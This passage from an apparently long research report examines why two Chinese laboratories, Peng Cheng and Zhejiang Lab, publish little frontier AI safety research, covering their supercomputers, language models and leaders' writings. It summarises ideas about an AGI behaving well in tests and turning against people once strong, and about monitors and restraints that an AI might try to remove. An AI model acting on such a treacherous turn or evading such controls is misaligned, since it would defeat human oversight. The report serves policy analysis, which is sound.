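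Secrecy could explain that gap. If the laboratory has measured how well AI models can break into infrastructure, its military partners or the central government might not want it to publish the results. But the laboratory's researchers publish openly on finding software flaws and tricking AI models. Secrecy is also a poor explanation for the lack of alignment papers, since a method for making a model more honest would reveal little that an enemy could use.

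Security work may also satisfy officials who ask for *anquan*, which would leave the laboratory with little reason to add frontier-safety research. City University of Macau presents the Pengcheng Cup as a response to the national cybersecurity strategy, so the contest helps the laboratory show that it serves a state priority. But no known document shows an official accepting a contest or a cyber range as a substitute for research on dangerous AI, so this part of the explanation is a guess.

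If security work were the main thing crowding out frontier-safety research, Zhejiang Lab should publish more of that research than Peng Cheng, because networks and security are less central to its work. Yet Zhejiang Lab is also missing from the named lists of leading frontier-safety groups. The comparison is imperfect because Zhejiang Lab has done security work too. Cary found that it had its own cyber range, advertised for people who could build ranges, and worked with Qi An Xin on attacks against industrial control systems. Even so, a security background is unlikely to be the main reason for the small output at both laboratories.

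## What Peng Cheng's leading scientists wrote about dangerous AI

By 2021, two of Peng Cheng Laboratory's senior scientists had written about dangerous AI, well before it became an established research subject in China. Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, had co-written an article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that can handle every kind of intelligent task. Fang Binxing, whom MERICS credits with creating the cyber range, had published a book on AI *anquan*. Their writings can help show whether the laboratory's leaders were unaware of the problem.

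### What the 2021 article argued

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warned that catastrophe is the default outcome if AI advances far enough to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly design better machines. Their paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared in Chinese in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Gao is the last of the seven authors. The second last is Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute.

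The article names three sources of risk:

- **Models that nobody can explain.** Doctors can check statistically how often an AI system's diagnoses are right. If they do not know which facts about a patient it used, they cannot fully trust a particular result or rule out that something has interfered with the system's purpose.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** A European rocket launch failed because a number was too long for the hardware to handle. Hackers would also be likely to attack AGI once it was in wide use.
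- **Uncontrollable consciousness.** An AGI that sets the rules for its own development could improve itself again and again until it was far beyond human understanding.

Liu and colleagues proposed assessing the danger by a system's capability, motivation and behaviour. Capability becomes critical when computers can design intelligence without human help. Motivation becomes hard to judge once an AI is conscious and surpasses people in every ability, because it might then stop obeying them. Behaviour in early tests is a poor guide, because an AGI can work out its own strategy and may act differently later. This is a serious objection to any safety programme that relies on testing, and Liu and colleagues did not suggest a better test.

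Their most practical proposal was to control an AGI's actions instead of its thinking. They imagined an AGI with one network that holds its values and guides its reasoning, and another that carries out its actions. The values network would be too complex to restrict directly, so engineers would write explicit rules for the action network and block forbidden actions one by one. A monitor based on trusted computing, a defence against malicious code, would follow the sequence of actions and interrupt the AGI if it departed from human values. Peng Cheng's security specialists would have had relevant skills to build this monitor.

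Other proposals were much less specific. The authors wanted a mathematical explanation of deep learning, models based on the human brain, and standards for model design, training, data and *anquan*. Once AGI was in use, developers would have to guard against deepfakes, design errors and malicious components from outside suppliers. They would also have to give the AGI good motives and human values.

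### What the authors took from abroad

Most of the article's ideas about motives and values come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which the authors cite five times. One is the "treacherous turn", when an AI that obeyed while it was weak turns against people after it becomes strong. They also adopted Bostrom's four ways to choose an AI's motives:

- Direct specification gives the AI explicit rules or goals. A goal must be exact, because an AI told to make people smile could stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy.
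- Domesticity shapes the AI's motives so that it limits its own ambitions and stays within a set range of behaviour.
- Augmentation starts with an agent whose motives are already good and makes it more intelligent, although its motives might not survive the change.
- Indirect normativity gives the AI a procedure for working out the right standards itself.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by the American researcher Dario Amodei and others, had much less influence on Liu and colleagues, who cite it once, in their introduction, as an example of foreign interest in the subject. The paper broke the problem of accidents into questions that researchers could study on existing systems, such as how to stop an AI from earning its reward by cheating. The Chinese article uses none of this, so it gave readers reasons to worry about AGI but few experiments that a laboratory could start immediately.

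The ambiguity of *anquan* also affected how the authors saw foreign work. They cited an American "AI *anquan* commission" as evidence that other countries were studying the risks of AGI. This was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose main concern was AI for American security and defence.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, calls Liu and colleagues' article one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI, but also meandering and perhaps confused. For example, Liu and colleagues treat consciousness as a source of danger in one passage and as a research goal in another. They also recommend evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep the best, as a feasible way to give an AGI human values, but in the next paragraph they conclude that reproducing the way people acquired their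 values would be extremely difficult and would require simulating a whole brain. These are fair criticisms of the article as a research plan, but they do not weaken the evidence that Gao had encountered the main arguments about loss of control.

### Whose work it was

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* was formally the work of Peking University, not Peng Cheng. The only affiliation the journal gives is the university's computer science department, where Gao also worked.

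Gao may have contributed little to the article. Huang wrote or co-wrote four of the 23 works it cites, and Gao none. The article's favoured route to AGI, a "neurocomputer" that imitates the brain, is Huang's research subject. Gao is listed last, a position that often goes to a senior scientist who supervised the work or secured its funding. Still, Gao agreed to be named as an author, and the article predicts catastrophe as the default outcome.

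The money came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, through a consulting project on the *anquan* and "independent control" of new-generation AI. "Independent control" is the official term for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The same issue of the journal carried at least four more articles under the project's title:

| Article | Senior scientist | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks* | Fang Binxing | How attackers could use AI, and how China should respond |
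| *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense* | Fang Binxing | How AI can help to defend networks |
| *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* | Zhu Shiqiang | How AI can keep information within political, legal and moral limits |
| *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* | Gao Wen | Machine rights, public trust, data and legal responsibility |

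Zhu was director of Zhejiang Lab before Wang Jian, so leaders of both laboratories took part in a national project on AI *anquan* in 2021. Zhu and Wang (2021) proposed a cyber range for attacking and defending online content, and a large simulator of society for contests over public opinion. Liu, Yang and Gao (2021) instead wanted regulation to expand in stages as AI advanced, with enough room for public debate about its safety. Gao's co-authors on that article were also at Peking University. Both of Gao's contributions therefore came from the university, and neither is evidence that Peng Cheng's staff had begun to work on AGI risk.

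### What the authors asked the state to do

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that China was behind other countries on AGI safety and that its researchers and companies mostly focused on developing AI. They recommended more international cooperation, including shared research, and cited a 2018 declaration by 25 European countries as a model. They also wanted China to train more AGI specialists, as well as managers and entrepreneurs who could bring the technology to market. They urged policymakers to track AGI's development, follow the policy debate abroad, and think earlier and more deeply about China's own AGI policy.

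These recommendations would have cost very little to carry out. The authors did not ask the government to fund a safety programme, create an institute or require developers to test their models. Gao and Huang both sat on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, so they were well placed to do so. They may have made such a request in private, but the article contains no task that an official could have assigned to Peng Cheng or anyone else.

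### Fang Binxing's categories

Fang has been interested in AI *anquan* since at least 2020, when *人工智能安全* ("AI *anquan*") appeared in Chinese. *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*, an English book he co-wrote in 2025, separates the meanings that the Chinese word combines. "AI for security" means using AI to protect other things, such as networks. "AI security" concerns weaknesses inside an AI system. In the book's chapter *AI Security*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace these weaknesses to the system's data, software framework, algorithms, model and operation. The third category, "AI safety", is the closest to frontier safety.

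The book also covers what Fang calls the "artificial intelligence actant", apparently an AI system that can act on its own, such as a robot. Fang proposes to assess actants for danger and restrain them with a "safety hoop". The term probably alludes to the headband that tightens when the Monkey King, the hero of a classic Chinese novel, misbehaves.

A restraint on systems that act independently is clearly relevant to loss of control. A hoop that stops a robot with a faulty sensor is ordinary engineering, but a hoop for an AI that understands the restraint and tries to remove it would have to solve the problem of the treacherous turn. It is unconfirmed whether Fang's design covers this harder case. In *The Future of AI Security* (2025), Gu and Fang ask how people can prevent and control threats to AI safety. The book is the most recent publicly known work on the subject by either of Peng Cheng's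 two scientists, but it may owe much to its Chinese predecessor, in which case it is weak evidence of what Fang thinks about the latest models.

Fang, Shi and colleagues (2021) expected AI to launch huge attacks that overwhelm websites, impersonate people convincingly and aim malicious code precisely. They expected later attacks to adapt to their surroundings, cooperate with one another and evolve. Fang had therefore identified early one of the main dangers that frontier-safety research addresses. But the article's remedy was for China to strengthen its own AI systems for attack and defence and build matching capabilities. The remedy also included more testing, to make these systems ready for use sooner.

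Jia, Fang and colleagues (2021) came slightly closer to studying the AI itself. Most of their article is about an AI "knowledge brain" that would help detect network attacks, but one of its three recommendations is to assess how secure AI technology is.

Fang's work on these questions is also hard to attribute to Peng Cheng. The biography in the English book mentions posts at China Electronics Corporation, Guangzhou University and the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, but not the laboratory. The two chapters Fang wrote with Gu Zhaoquan and others list only the university affiliations. The Shenzhen campus hosted Peng Cheng when it began, so the people involved may overlap, but neither scientist presented these writings as the laboratory's research.

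### Huang Tiejun and the institute in Beijing

Huang, who also directed an institute, has been more outspoken than Gao. In 2015 Huang wrote that nothing fundamental prevented machines from surpassing the human brain, and was hopeful about the result while admitting that they might turn out to be "angels or devils". Three years later Huang publicly disagreed with the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua, who had advised against active research on AGI, arguing that people could not stop the evolution of intelligence.

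Huang's concern became more visible after the 2021 article. That year Huang endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on alignment, and in 2023 signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 Huang preferred speeding up work on defences to slowing work on capabilities, comparing this to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear. Huang has also said that spending on AI's risks should match the enthusiasm for developing it, but doubted that it would.

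BAAI gave safety some attention, and its chairman publicly discussed AGI with Russell. But *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* concludes that the institute has not been a major producer of safety research, despite Huang's views. Concordia AI's 2024 survey supports this conclusion, as it named no key group at BAAI. There is also no known link between the 2021 article and the two key groups at Peking University, where Huang and Gao both worked.

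### From awareness to a research programme

Peng Cheng's director knew the argument for catastrophic risk two years before Concordia AI's database begins, and one of its department heads was writing about how to restrain AI systems. Ignorance among its leaders therefore cannot explain why the lab publishes so little frontier-safety research. The two men may have raised the subject only to look far-sighted, which may be why some Chinese experts comment on AI safety. But in 2021 there was little prestige to gain from it in China, and both were writing in Chinese for a domestic audience.

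Lack of urgency remains a plausible explanation. Liu and colleagues treated AGI as a future technology, probably built from brain research that would take up to 20 years. They did not mention large language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before. A director could have agreed with the whole article and still seen no reason to test the models the laboratory was then training. The explanation is weaker for the years after 2023, when language models became the main subject of safety research in China, but no later statement by Gao on AGI risk is known. Gao's views may have changed without Gao saying so publicly.

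No project at Peng Cheng is known to have resulted from these texts. The closest candidate is Hu Ning's jailbreak paper, but it is not about controlling an AGI. A research programme would have needed staff, computing time and a place among the tasks the laboratory's funders expected it to complete. Gao had some influence over all three, but may not have made the final decisions.

Huang was more worried about dangerous AI than Gao appears to have been, but BAAI still did not become a leading safety institute. This makes it less likely that a more worried director would have been enough to make Peng Cheng one. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhou Bowen expressed public concern about safety and the laboratory also had a large research programme, so a leader's views may matter when an institute also gives researchers the time and money to act on them.

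## Peng Cheng's computers and language models, and who aligned them

Peng Cheng Laboratory runs some of China's most powerful AI computers and has trained language models with about 200 billion parameters, so staff who wanted to study dangerous AI had computers and models to work with. How the laboratory used them is better evidence of its priorities than its director's writings on artificial general intelligence.

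### The Cloud Brain machines

The laboratory calls its AI supercomputers Peng Cheng Cloud Brain. By mid-2021 it was running Cloud Brain II, which had 4,096 of Huawei's Ascend 910 AI processors and 2,048 conventional processors. The figures come from Gao (2021), *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain*, a set of slides for AI for Good, a United Nations programme. Each Ascend chip could perform 256 trillion operations a second in half precision, a compact number format common in AI. The whole machine could therefore reach about 1,050 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second).

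Cloud Brain II was fast by international standards. In the June 2021 round of MLPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly computers train standard AI models, it ranked first among systems of its size on a language task and second on an image task. Gao listed very large AI models, drug research and brain-inspired computing among its uses.

Its successor, Cloud Brain III, is the only Shenzhen project on the central government's list of major scientific facilities for 2021 to 2025. The laboratory leads the project. According to Cailian Press's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026), the finished machine should reach 16,000 petaflops. That is about 15 times the speed of Cloud Brain II if both figures use the same number format. In June 2026, Cloud Brain III ranked first in IO500, a world ranking of how fast supercomputers store and retrieve data. By mid-October, 10,000 petaflops were in trial operation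 while building continued, according to 睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026).

Peng Cheng's machine is large but no longer exceptional in China. Cailian Press expects Cloud Brain III to be the country's largest scientific facility of its kind, but that category leaves out many computers. The Beijing Municipal Government reported in *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) that the city's public AI platform had passed 10,000 petaflops by March 2025. Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, described Sugon 8000, a commercial system that can link more than 100,000 AI processors.

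In July 2026 the laboratory's Cloud Brain received a first-class National Science and Technology Progress Award, as Nanfang Daily's *“鹏城云脑”获国家科技进步奖一等奖* (2026) reported.

### Computing power, data and models for others

Gao's slides begin with a summary of the laboratory's work for AI for Good, which was to provide computing power, data and models to the AI community. The computing power had to be sufficient for large models, the data had to be plentiful but protected, and the models had to be open source. This is the clearest known statement by the laboratory's director of its role as a supplier.

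The laboratory supported that role with money and computing time. It backed OpenI, an open-source AI community that promised developers at least 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) over three years from 2020. A related website hosted more than 26,000 software projects. For a national software contest, the laboratory set aside more than 80 petaflops of Cloud Brain II's computing power for over 5,000 entrants. In early 2021 OpenI organised teams to adapt existing AI models to MindSpore, Huawei's software for building and training models. Three rounds produced more than 70 models.

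Gao's slides describe a national AI competition on video quality, wireless signals, satellite images and recognising the same person across different cameras, none of which concerns the safety of AI models. Being a supplier to others does not by itself exclude safety research, since a laboratory in that role could also have offered prizes and computing time for breaking a language model's safeguards.

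The China Computing Network is meant to connect computing centres across the country so that a user in one city can run a job on a machine in another. Cloud Brain III is to be one of its core nodes. In April 2025 Peng Cheng set up a joint computing-network laboratory with Tianyi Cloud, the cloud business of the state-owned operator China Telecom. Tianyi Cloud said that Peng Cheng would contribute basic research and technical breakthroughs, which the company would bring to industry and the market. The stated aims were to remove technical bottlenecks and develop domestic technology.

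### Security as the protection of data

A third of the outline in Gao's slides deals with security, and all of it concerns data. Hospitals, banks, police forces and city governments hold records that would be useful for training AI, but they cannot simply hand them over. The laboratory's answer was to move the program to the data instead of moving the data to the developer:

1. The owner classifies the data by sensitivity and places it on a trusted platform.
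2. A developer writes and tests a program with sample or artificial data in a separate workspace.
3. The program runs on the full data in a closed environment that the developer cannot enter.
4. Reviewers check the results before release, so that a finished model can leave but the original records cannot.

The slides describe the platform as an "AI range" made possible by cyber range technology. If this is the AI range that Qi An Xin won the contract to build, it was meant at least partly as a secure place to build models from other people's data.

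Gao also listed the security risks of this arrangement, including theft by insiders, theft by outside code, and private records being smuggled out of the platform in a result that looks harmless. Nothing in the list concerns what the finished model might do, although Gao co-wrote the article on AGI risk in the same year. The talk was about data sharing, so the omission does not prove a lack of interest, but it shows how the laboratory could have a serious programme on *anquan* in AI without any research on dangerous models.

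### From PanGu-α to Peng Cheng Mind

The laboratory's language models range from some of the largest of 2021 to a very small one in 2025.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Hardware | Main partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 2021 | 200 billion, with smaller versions | Ascend 910 | Huawei |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 260 billion | Baidu's machines and Cloud Brain II | Baidu |
| Peng Cheng Mind | About 2023 to 2024 | 201 billion, with a 7-billion version | Ascend 910 | None named |
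| Peng Cheng Mind 33B | By 2025 | 33 billion | Unconfirmed | Yang Yaodong, for alignment |
| PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B | December 2025 | About 2 billion | Ascend 910A | Apparently a Tsinghua group |

PanGu-α showed early on that Chinese chips could train a very large model. Gao called it the first Chinese-language model with 200 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion. PanGu-α's developers published its code, parameters and training text, while OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a service.

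The detailed results in Gao's slides come from a version of PanGu-α with only 2.6 billion parameters, which the laboratory compared with a Chinese model of the same size on 16 language tasks. The PanGu version did better on 11 tasks with no worked examples in the prompt, and on 13 with several examples. The comparison did not include the leading American models, so neither these results nor the full model's size shows that PanGu-α matched GPT-3.

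PanGu-α was one of a family of five models. The other four handled images, several kinds of data at once, translation between many languages, and graphs (networks of connected items). The image model drew on traffic and public-security scenes, and the laboratory intended it for uses such as managing traffic.

Peng Cheng Laboratory developed ERNIE 3.0 Titan with the internet company Baidu. Of the laboratory's 2021 models, it came closest to alignment research. Its developers trained it to distinguish genuine text from model-written text so that it could favour more credible answers. They also let users control features of its output, such as topic and sentiment. These methods make a model more reliable and easier to direct, but they do not test whether it would help with an attack or resist human control.

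Peng Cheng Laboratory built Peng Cheng Mind, whose Chinese name is Naohai, on PanGu-α. According to the laboratory's model card, the larger version has 201.1 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The laboratory describes the model as a "seed application" for the computing network. It wanted universities and companies to use and study the model to strengthen China's own AI hardware and software. Outsiders could apply for a trial.

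The training run probably used most of Cloud Brain II's 4,096 processors. According to an earlier version of the card, 48 groups of processors handled different batches of text, each group split the model into 18 successive stages, and 4 processors shared each stage. That makes 3,456 processors, which is also the number of files in which the laboratory saved the trained model.

The newest known model with the Naohai name is far smaller. It was trained on 2.2 trillion tokens, according to thu-pacman's model card, *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B*. The thu-pacman account appears to belong to a Tsinghua University group, which released the training data as well as the model. The *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) reports that the model averaged 67.74 on one set of benchmarks, slightly below Google's Gemma2-2B at 69.16. The name and the chips suggest that Peng Cheng was involved, but its exact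 role is unconfirmed.

### How close the models came to the frontier

By a common rule of thumb, training a model like Peng Cheng Mind takes six operations per parameter per token. That comes to about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations for the large version, compared with about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 8 × 10²³ for the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, are roughly ten times the figure for Peng Cheng Mind.

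By this measure Peng Cheng Mind was well past GPT-3 and probably about a generation behind the best American model. It may have been less capable than its computation suggests, because it was trained on little text for its size. It had about 7 tokens for each parameter, against nearly 29 for Llama 2. Research from 2022 had found that about 20 was an efficient ratio, so a smaller model trained on more text would probably have performed better. The card gives no benchmark scores that could show how capable the model was.

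Concordia AI's threshold for frontier models is also roughly at the level of Llama 2. PanGu-α probably falls below it, but Peng Cheng Mind may have met it. If it did, a paper on how easily people could misuse Peng Cheng Mind would have counted as frontier-safety research.

After that the laboratory's known models fell behind. A model with 2 billion parameters was far from the frontier in December 2025. InternLM's *Intern-S1-Pro* describes a scientific model released by Shanghai AI Laboratory that has a trillion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Cailian Press describes Cloud Brain III as suitable for research on models of that size, but Peng Cheng is not known to have released one.

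### What the documentation reports about safety

The model card for Peng Cheng Mind reports no safety tests. It contains no figures on harmful answers, no account of which requests the model refuses and no description of attempts to break its safeguards. Most of it explains how to install, run and retrain the model on Huawei's chips.

The card has one paragraph on risk, and its main purpose is to limit liability. The laboratory states that it did its best to ensure that the training data complied with the rules, but that unforeseen problems could remain. It accepts no responsibility for any resulting problems, including data security problems, "public opinion risks", and harm from people who mislead, abuse or spread the model. The laboratory had therefore considered misuse, but it left users to deal with it.

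The documentation describes filtering mainly as a way to improve data. For PanGu-α, the laboratory reduced 80 terabytes of raw text to about 1.1 terabytes by cleaning, weighting and checking it for quality. Gao's slides give the purpose as keeping the data free of bias. Such filtering can remove some abusive text, but without tests of how the finished model responds to dangerous requests, nobody outside the laboratory could judge whether the filtering had made it safer.

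The laboratory may have tested the model privately before letting outsiders try it, especially for political content. Model cards also vary in detail, and many developers published little about safety in 2023. But safety results would have been useful for a model offered as a base for other people's products, and the laboratory did publish other details, including learning rates and file names.

### Yang Yaodong and the 33-billion-parameter model

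The best evidence that anyone aligned a Peng Cheng model is a single sentence in *Yaodong Yang*, a Berggruen Institute biography. According to the biography, Yang took "the leadership role in the alignment and open-source efforts" for Pengcheng Naohai 33B, a Chinese company's model called Baichuan2, and a Hong Kong model called HKGAI.

Yang is an assistant professor at Peking University and chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The biography dates from a fellowship that Yang held in 2024 and 2025, so the work on the Peng Cheng model had probably begun by then. The biography gives no date, method or publication for that work. No paper or card for the 33-billion-parameter model is publicly known, and the card for Peng Cheng Mind mentions only versions with 7 billion and 201 billion parameters.

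The method is therefore a matter of inference from Yang's other research. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* credits Yang's team with a dataset called BeaverTails and two methods, Safe RLHF and Aligner. Any of them would have suited the Peng Cheng model:

- **BeaverTails** is a collection of questions and answers in which people judged separately how helpful and how harmless each answer was. Developers can use these judgements to train a model or to check its answers.
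- **Safe RLHF** adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. It uses one scoring model for helpfulness (the reward, R) and another for harm (the cost, C). Training makes the average of R as high as possible while keeping the average of C below a limit. In practice, the language model is trained to increase R − λC, and the weight λ rises whenever its answers exceed the limit on harm.
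- **Aligner** is a small, separate model that rewrites the answers of a larger one. Its developers train it on pairs of worse and better answers, so it learns what to correct. The larger model needs no further training.

Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harmfulness separately, so engineers can see which is changing and adjust the balance. If annotators give each answer a single mark instead, a model that refuses every difficult question may score as well as one that answers carefully.

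Whether Yang's team was doing frontier-safety research or content control depends on which examples annotators marked as harmful, whatever method the team used. The word "alignment" in a biography could refer to either.

It is just as unclear who published the work. The university's description of Yang's achievements lists the dataset and both methods, and says that Yang secured more than 30 million yuan in project funding from national science funders, city science commissions and joint laboratories with companies. It does not mention Peng Cheng in connection with either the work or the funding. If Yang's team published a paper based on the Naohai model but gave only its university affiliation, the paper would not add to the laboratory's count.

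### Alignment from universities

Yang's case supports the idea that Peng Cheng gets alignment work from universities instead of building its own team. The three models in the biography had very different owners, which suggests that developers can bring in Yang's group when they need alignment work. Gao's post at Peking University would also have given the laboratory easy access to specialists there.

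But one sentence about one model is weak evidence for a general explanation. If the laboratory regularly asked universities to align its models, there should be joint papers, contracts or acknowledgements for several models, but none are publicly known. Yang may have taken on the Naohai model as a one-off project or used it mainly to test methods developed for other purposes.

The small Kaiyuan model suggests the laboratory relies on universities for more than alignment. If a Tsinghua group trained that model under the Naohai name, Peng Cheng's partners also do some of the central work of developing models. Alignment would then be one of several tasks the laboratory leaves to them, and its absence from Peng Cheng's own publications would need no explanation specific to alignment.

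### Why a supplier would still need to test

The evidence for the supplier explanation is stronger because it comes from the laboratory itself and covers several years. Gao described the role in 2021, the Peng Cheng Mind card repeated it two or three years later, and the work on the computing network continued it in 2025 and 2026. The explanation also fits what the documents leave out. Engineers who see a model mainly as a demonstration of Chinese chips will report how many processors it needs and how reliably it trains, and will leave the question of how it responds to malicious requests to whoever builds a product with it.

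However, this is a weak defence for publishing so little safety research, because a supplier should test its models even if other companies sell the final product. The supplier knows the training data and can change a model before anyone else receives it. Customers may lack the staff to test it thoroughly, and if each tests it separately, they will repeat the same work. Once the parameters are public, the supplier can't withdraw a dangerous model from everyone who has a copy.

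Testing would also have needed far less computing power than training. According to the card, the large version of Peng Cheng Mind needed only 16 Ascend processors to answer questions, or 0.4% of those in Cloud Brain II. Retraining it took 144, or 3.5%. A small team could have questioned the model for weeks without seriously disrupting other users, so computing time was not the obstacle. The laboratory may, however, have lacked people who knew how to design the tests.

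The laboratory had a more reasonable excuse, which was that its models were weak. An engineer in 2023 could fairly have doubted that Peng Cheng Mind would give much help to someone planning a biological attack, since stronger models were already available elsewhere. That doubt would justify keeping tests for dangerous capabilities short, but it would not rule out alignment research, because researchers can study jailbreaks, deception and unlearning on models well behind the frontier. The excuse will become harder to defend if the laboratory uses Cloud Brain III to train a trillion-parameter model.

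## Zhejiang Lab's turn to scientific models and satellites

Zhejiang Lab has moved further from general language models than Peng Cheng Laboratory. Since Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, became its director in July 2023, its best-known projects have been AI models for earth science and astronomy, and satellites that run AI models in orbit. Its chatbot for geologists, GeoGPT, led to the nearest thing to a public dispute about safety at either laboratory.

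### From computing tools to scientific data

In September 2022, ten months before Wang arrived, the laboratory presented more than ten results at its largest such event since it opened. The provincial newspaper 浙江日报 (2022) highlighted intelligent computing, basic research, and devices for which China depended on foreign suppliers. One project, the "digital reactor", coordinated computers built on different technologies and the algorithms that ran on them. Without it, users had to adapt their programs for each type of computer or even write new ones. The newspaper also described intelligent computing as a new way of doing science, so the laboratory's interest in scientific AI began before Wang's appointment.

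By March 2026 the laboratory was presenting a different programme. Slides by Zhejiang Lab (2026) on its earth and space science centre list three "public technological products": a general science model, GeoGPT, and the astronomy model OneAstronomy. They also feature the Three-Body satellite constellation. The centre had about 220 full-time staff, equal to a tenth of the laboratory's workforce in 2023. The slides cover only one centre, so they do not show that the older work on sensing and networks has ended.

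Most of the steps in this change with known dates came after Wang's appointment. The satellite project began in about August 2024, and the laboratory took over the governance of GeoGPT in March 2025. Wang's background makes a personal influence on the change plausible. According to Yicai Global, Wang managed the development of Apsara, a cloud operating system, at Alibaba Cloud. The constellation extends shared computing to satellites.

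GeoGPT, however, began in 2022 at the Yunqi Academy of Engineering in Hangzhou. That date comes from Geoscientist's *Clarifications around GeoGPT use, independence and governance* (2025), a letter by the two co-chairs of the project's governance committee. Wang set up a foundation with the Yunqi name in 2017, according to a biography from GEO (2026), an intergovernmental group for earth observation. Wang may have brought GeoGPT to the laboratory. The official reasons for the reorganisation and its effect on other departments are unconfirmed. Wang was still director in July 2026.

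### Models that learn from measurements

According to the slides, language models learn about nature second-hand, from what people have written about it. About 75% of the information in earth science is in forms other than text, such as measurements of magnetic and gravitational fields. Astronomers work with images, spectra (light separated by wavelength) and light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes. Edwin Hubble combined all three to discover that the universe is expanding, according to the slides. The laboratory wants its models to learn directly from such data.

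Shi Junhui, a deputy director of the earth and space centre, made the same case in China Youth Daily's *三体计算星座* (2026). Wang went further at a conference in July 2026, arguing that the future lay in making scientific data central to AI models instead of building ever-bigger language models (Yicai Global, 2026).

This belief could help explain why the laboratory publishes so little frontier-safety research. Scientists who expect progress to come from measurements may see the dangers of large language models as a problem for the companies that build them. But neither Wang nor Shi mentioned safety in these remarks, so the link is an inference.

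Zhejiang Lab's general science model is the 021 Science Foundation Model. No public figure for its size is known, which makes it hard to compare with frontier models. The laboratory still relies on other developers' language models. *Open at the interface, closed at the core* (Cleverley, Errami and colleagues, 2026) found that its GeoGPT service offered users eight models in mid-2026, with a version of Alibaba's Qwen as the default.

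### AI models in orbit

The Three-Body constellation addresses a shortage of bandwidth. Satellites normally send raw data to the ground for processing, but less than a tenth of the useful data gets there. The laboratory and its partners put computers on the constellation's satellites to analyse the data in orbit and send down only the results.

*把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (戴, 2026) reports that the laboratory announced the plan in November 2024 and that the first 12 satellites went into orbit on 14 May 2025. The most powerful can perform 744 trillion operations a second. Two more satellites followed on 24 July 2026, by which time the constellation had 20 AI models in orbit.

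Tests so far have been modest but practical:

- In November 2025 a model noticed a fire in north-west China during routine photography and judged that it was probably burning straw.
- In February 2026 three satellites worked together to identify bodies of water that had frozen over.
- Two satellites use a model to recognise gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes of high-energy radiation from space. It cut the processing time from hours to seconds and the daily download from hundreds of megabytes to tens of kilobytes.

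The goal is 1,000 satellites by about 2032, so that one passes over every point on Earth every three minutes. Together they would perform a billion billion operations a second. That is roughly the speed of Cloud Brain II, the computer Peng Cheng was already running in 2021, if both figures count the same kind of operation. The constellation could therefore run many small models, but would be poorly suited to training a frontier one.

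One of the satellites launched in July 2026 carries a control model that the laboratory developed in-house. The model plans the satellite's tasks, monitors its condition and manages its commands. If clouds spoil a photograph, for example, the model stops the task and schedules another attempt. In Zhejiang Online's *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026), a leader of the technical team described the satellite as completely driven by AI.

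This control model is the part of the constellation closest to research on loss of control, because operators must be able to override a system that issues its own commands. The press reports describe what the model can do, but not any limits engineers have placed on it. Still, it is a narrow model that reschedules photographs, not a frontier model, and ordinary engineering checks should catch most of its failures.

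Companies and universities make and own the satellites, and the laboratory's role is to bring them together. Wang has said there is no hurry to decide what the constellation is for, because infrastructure is valuable mainly for the room it leaves for other people's ideas. Like Peng Cheng, the laboratory presents itself as a supplier and lets others decide many of the uses.

### What geoscientists objected to in GeoGPT

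GeoGPT is a chatbot that extracts data from scientific papers, answers questions and interprets geological maps. It began as part of Deep-time Digital Earth (DDE), a China-led programme that the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) founded to link the world's geological data. Wang's sole-author conference abstract, *GeoGPT, the large earth science language model system* (2024), explains that the team started from leading open-source language models.

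The dispute began in 2024, after Paul Cleverley, a geologist and computer scientist at Robert Gordon University in Scotland, tested a prototype of GeoGPT. In *Geoscience AI in crisis?*, Cleverley reported that the chatbot had censored answers to some geological questions without always making this clear. It also gave no sources, and outsiders could not check whether its developers had trained it on copyrighted papers.

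Four senior members of DDE replied that they had noticed no censorship and thought it unlikely in a system about geology. They added that Cleverley had used an old version and that the team had largely solved its problems.

After the reply, the heads of the Geological Society of London, the Geological Society of America and an international geoethics association joined Cleverley in writing *Advancing transparent and ethical AI*. They objected to terms of use that banned content that "tarnishes the image of the state", meaning China. A leading European geoscientist also lost a job over the wider dispute, according to Voosen (2024), in *China's GeoGPT led to firing of top European geoscientist*.

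### How the project answered

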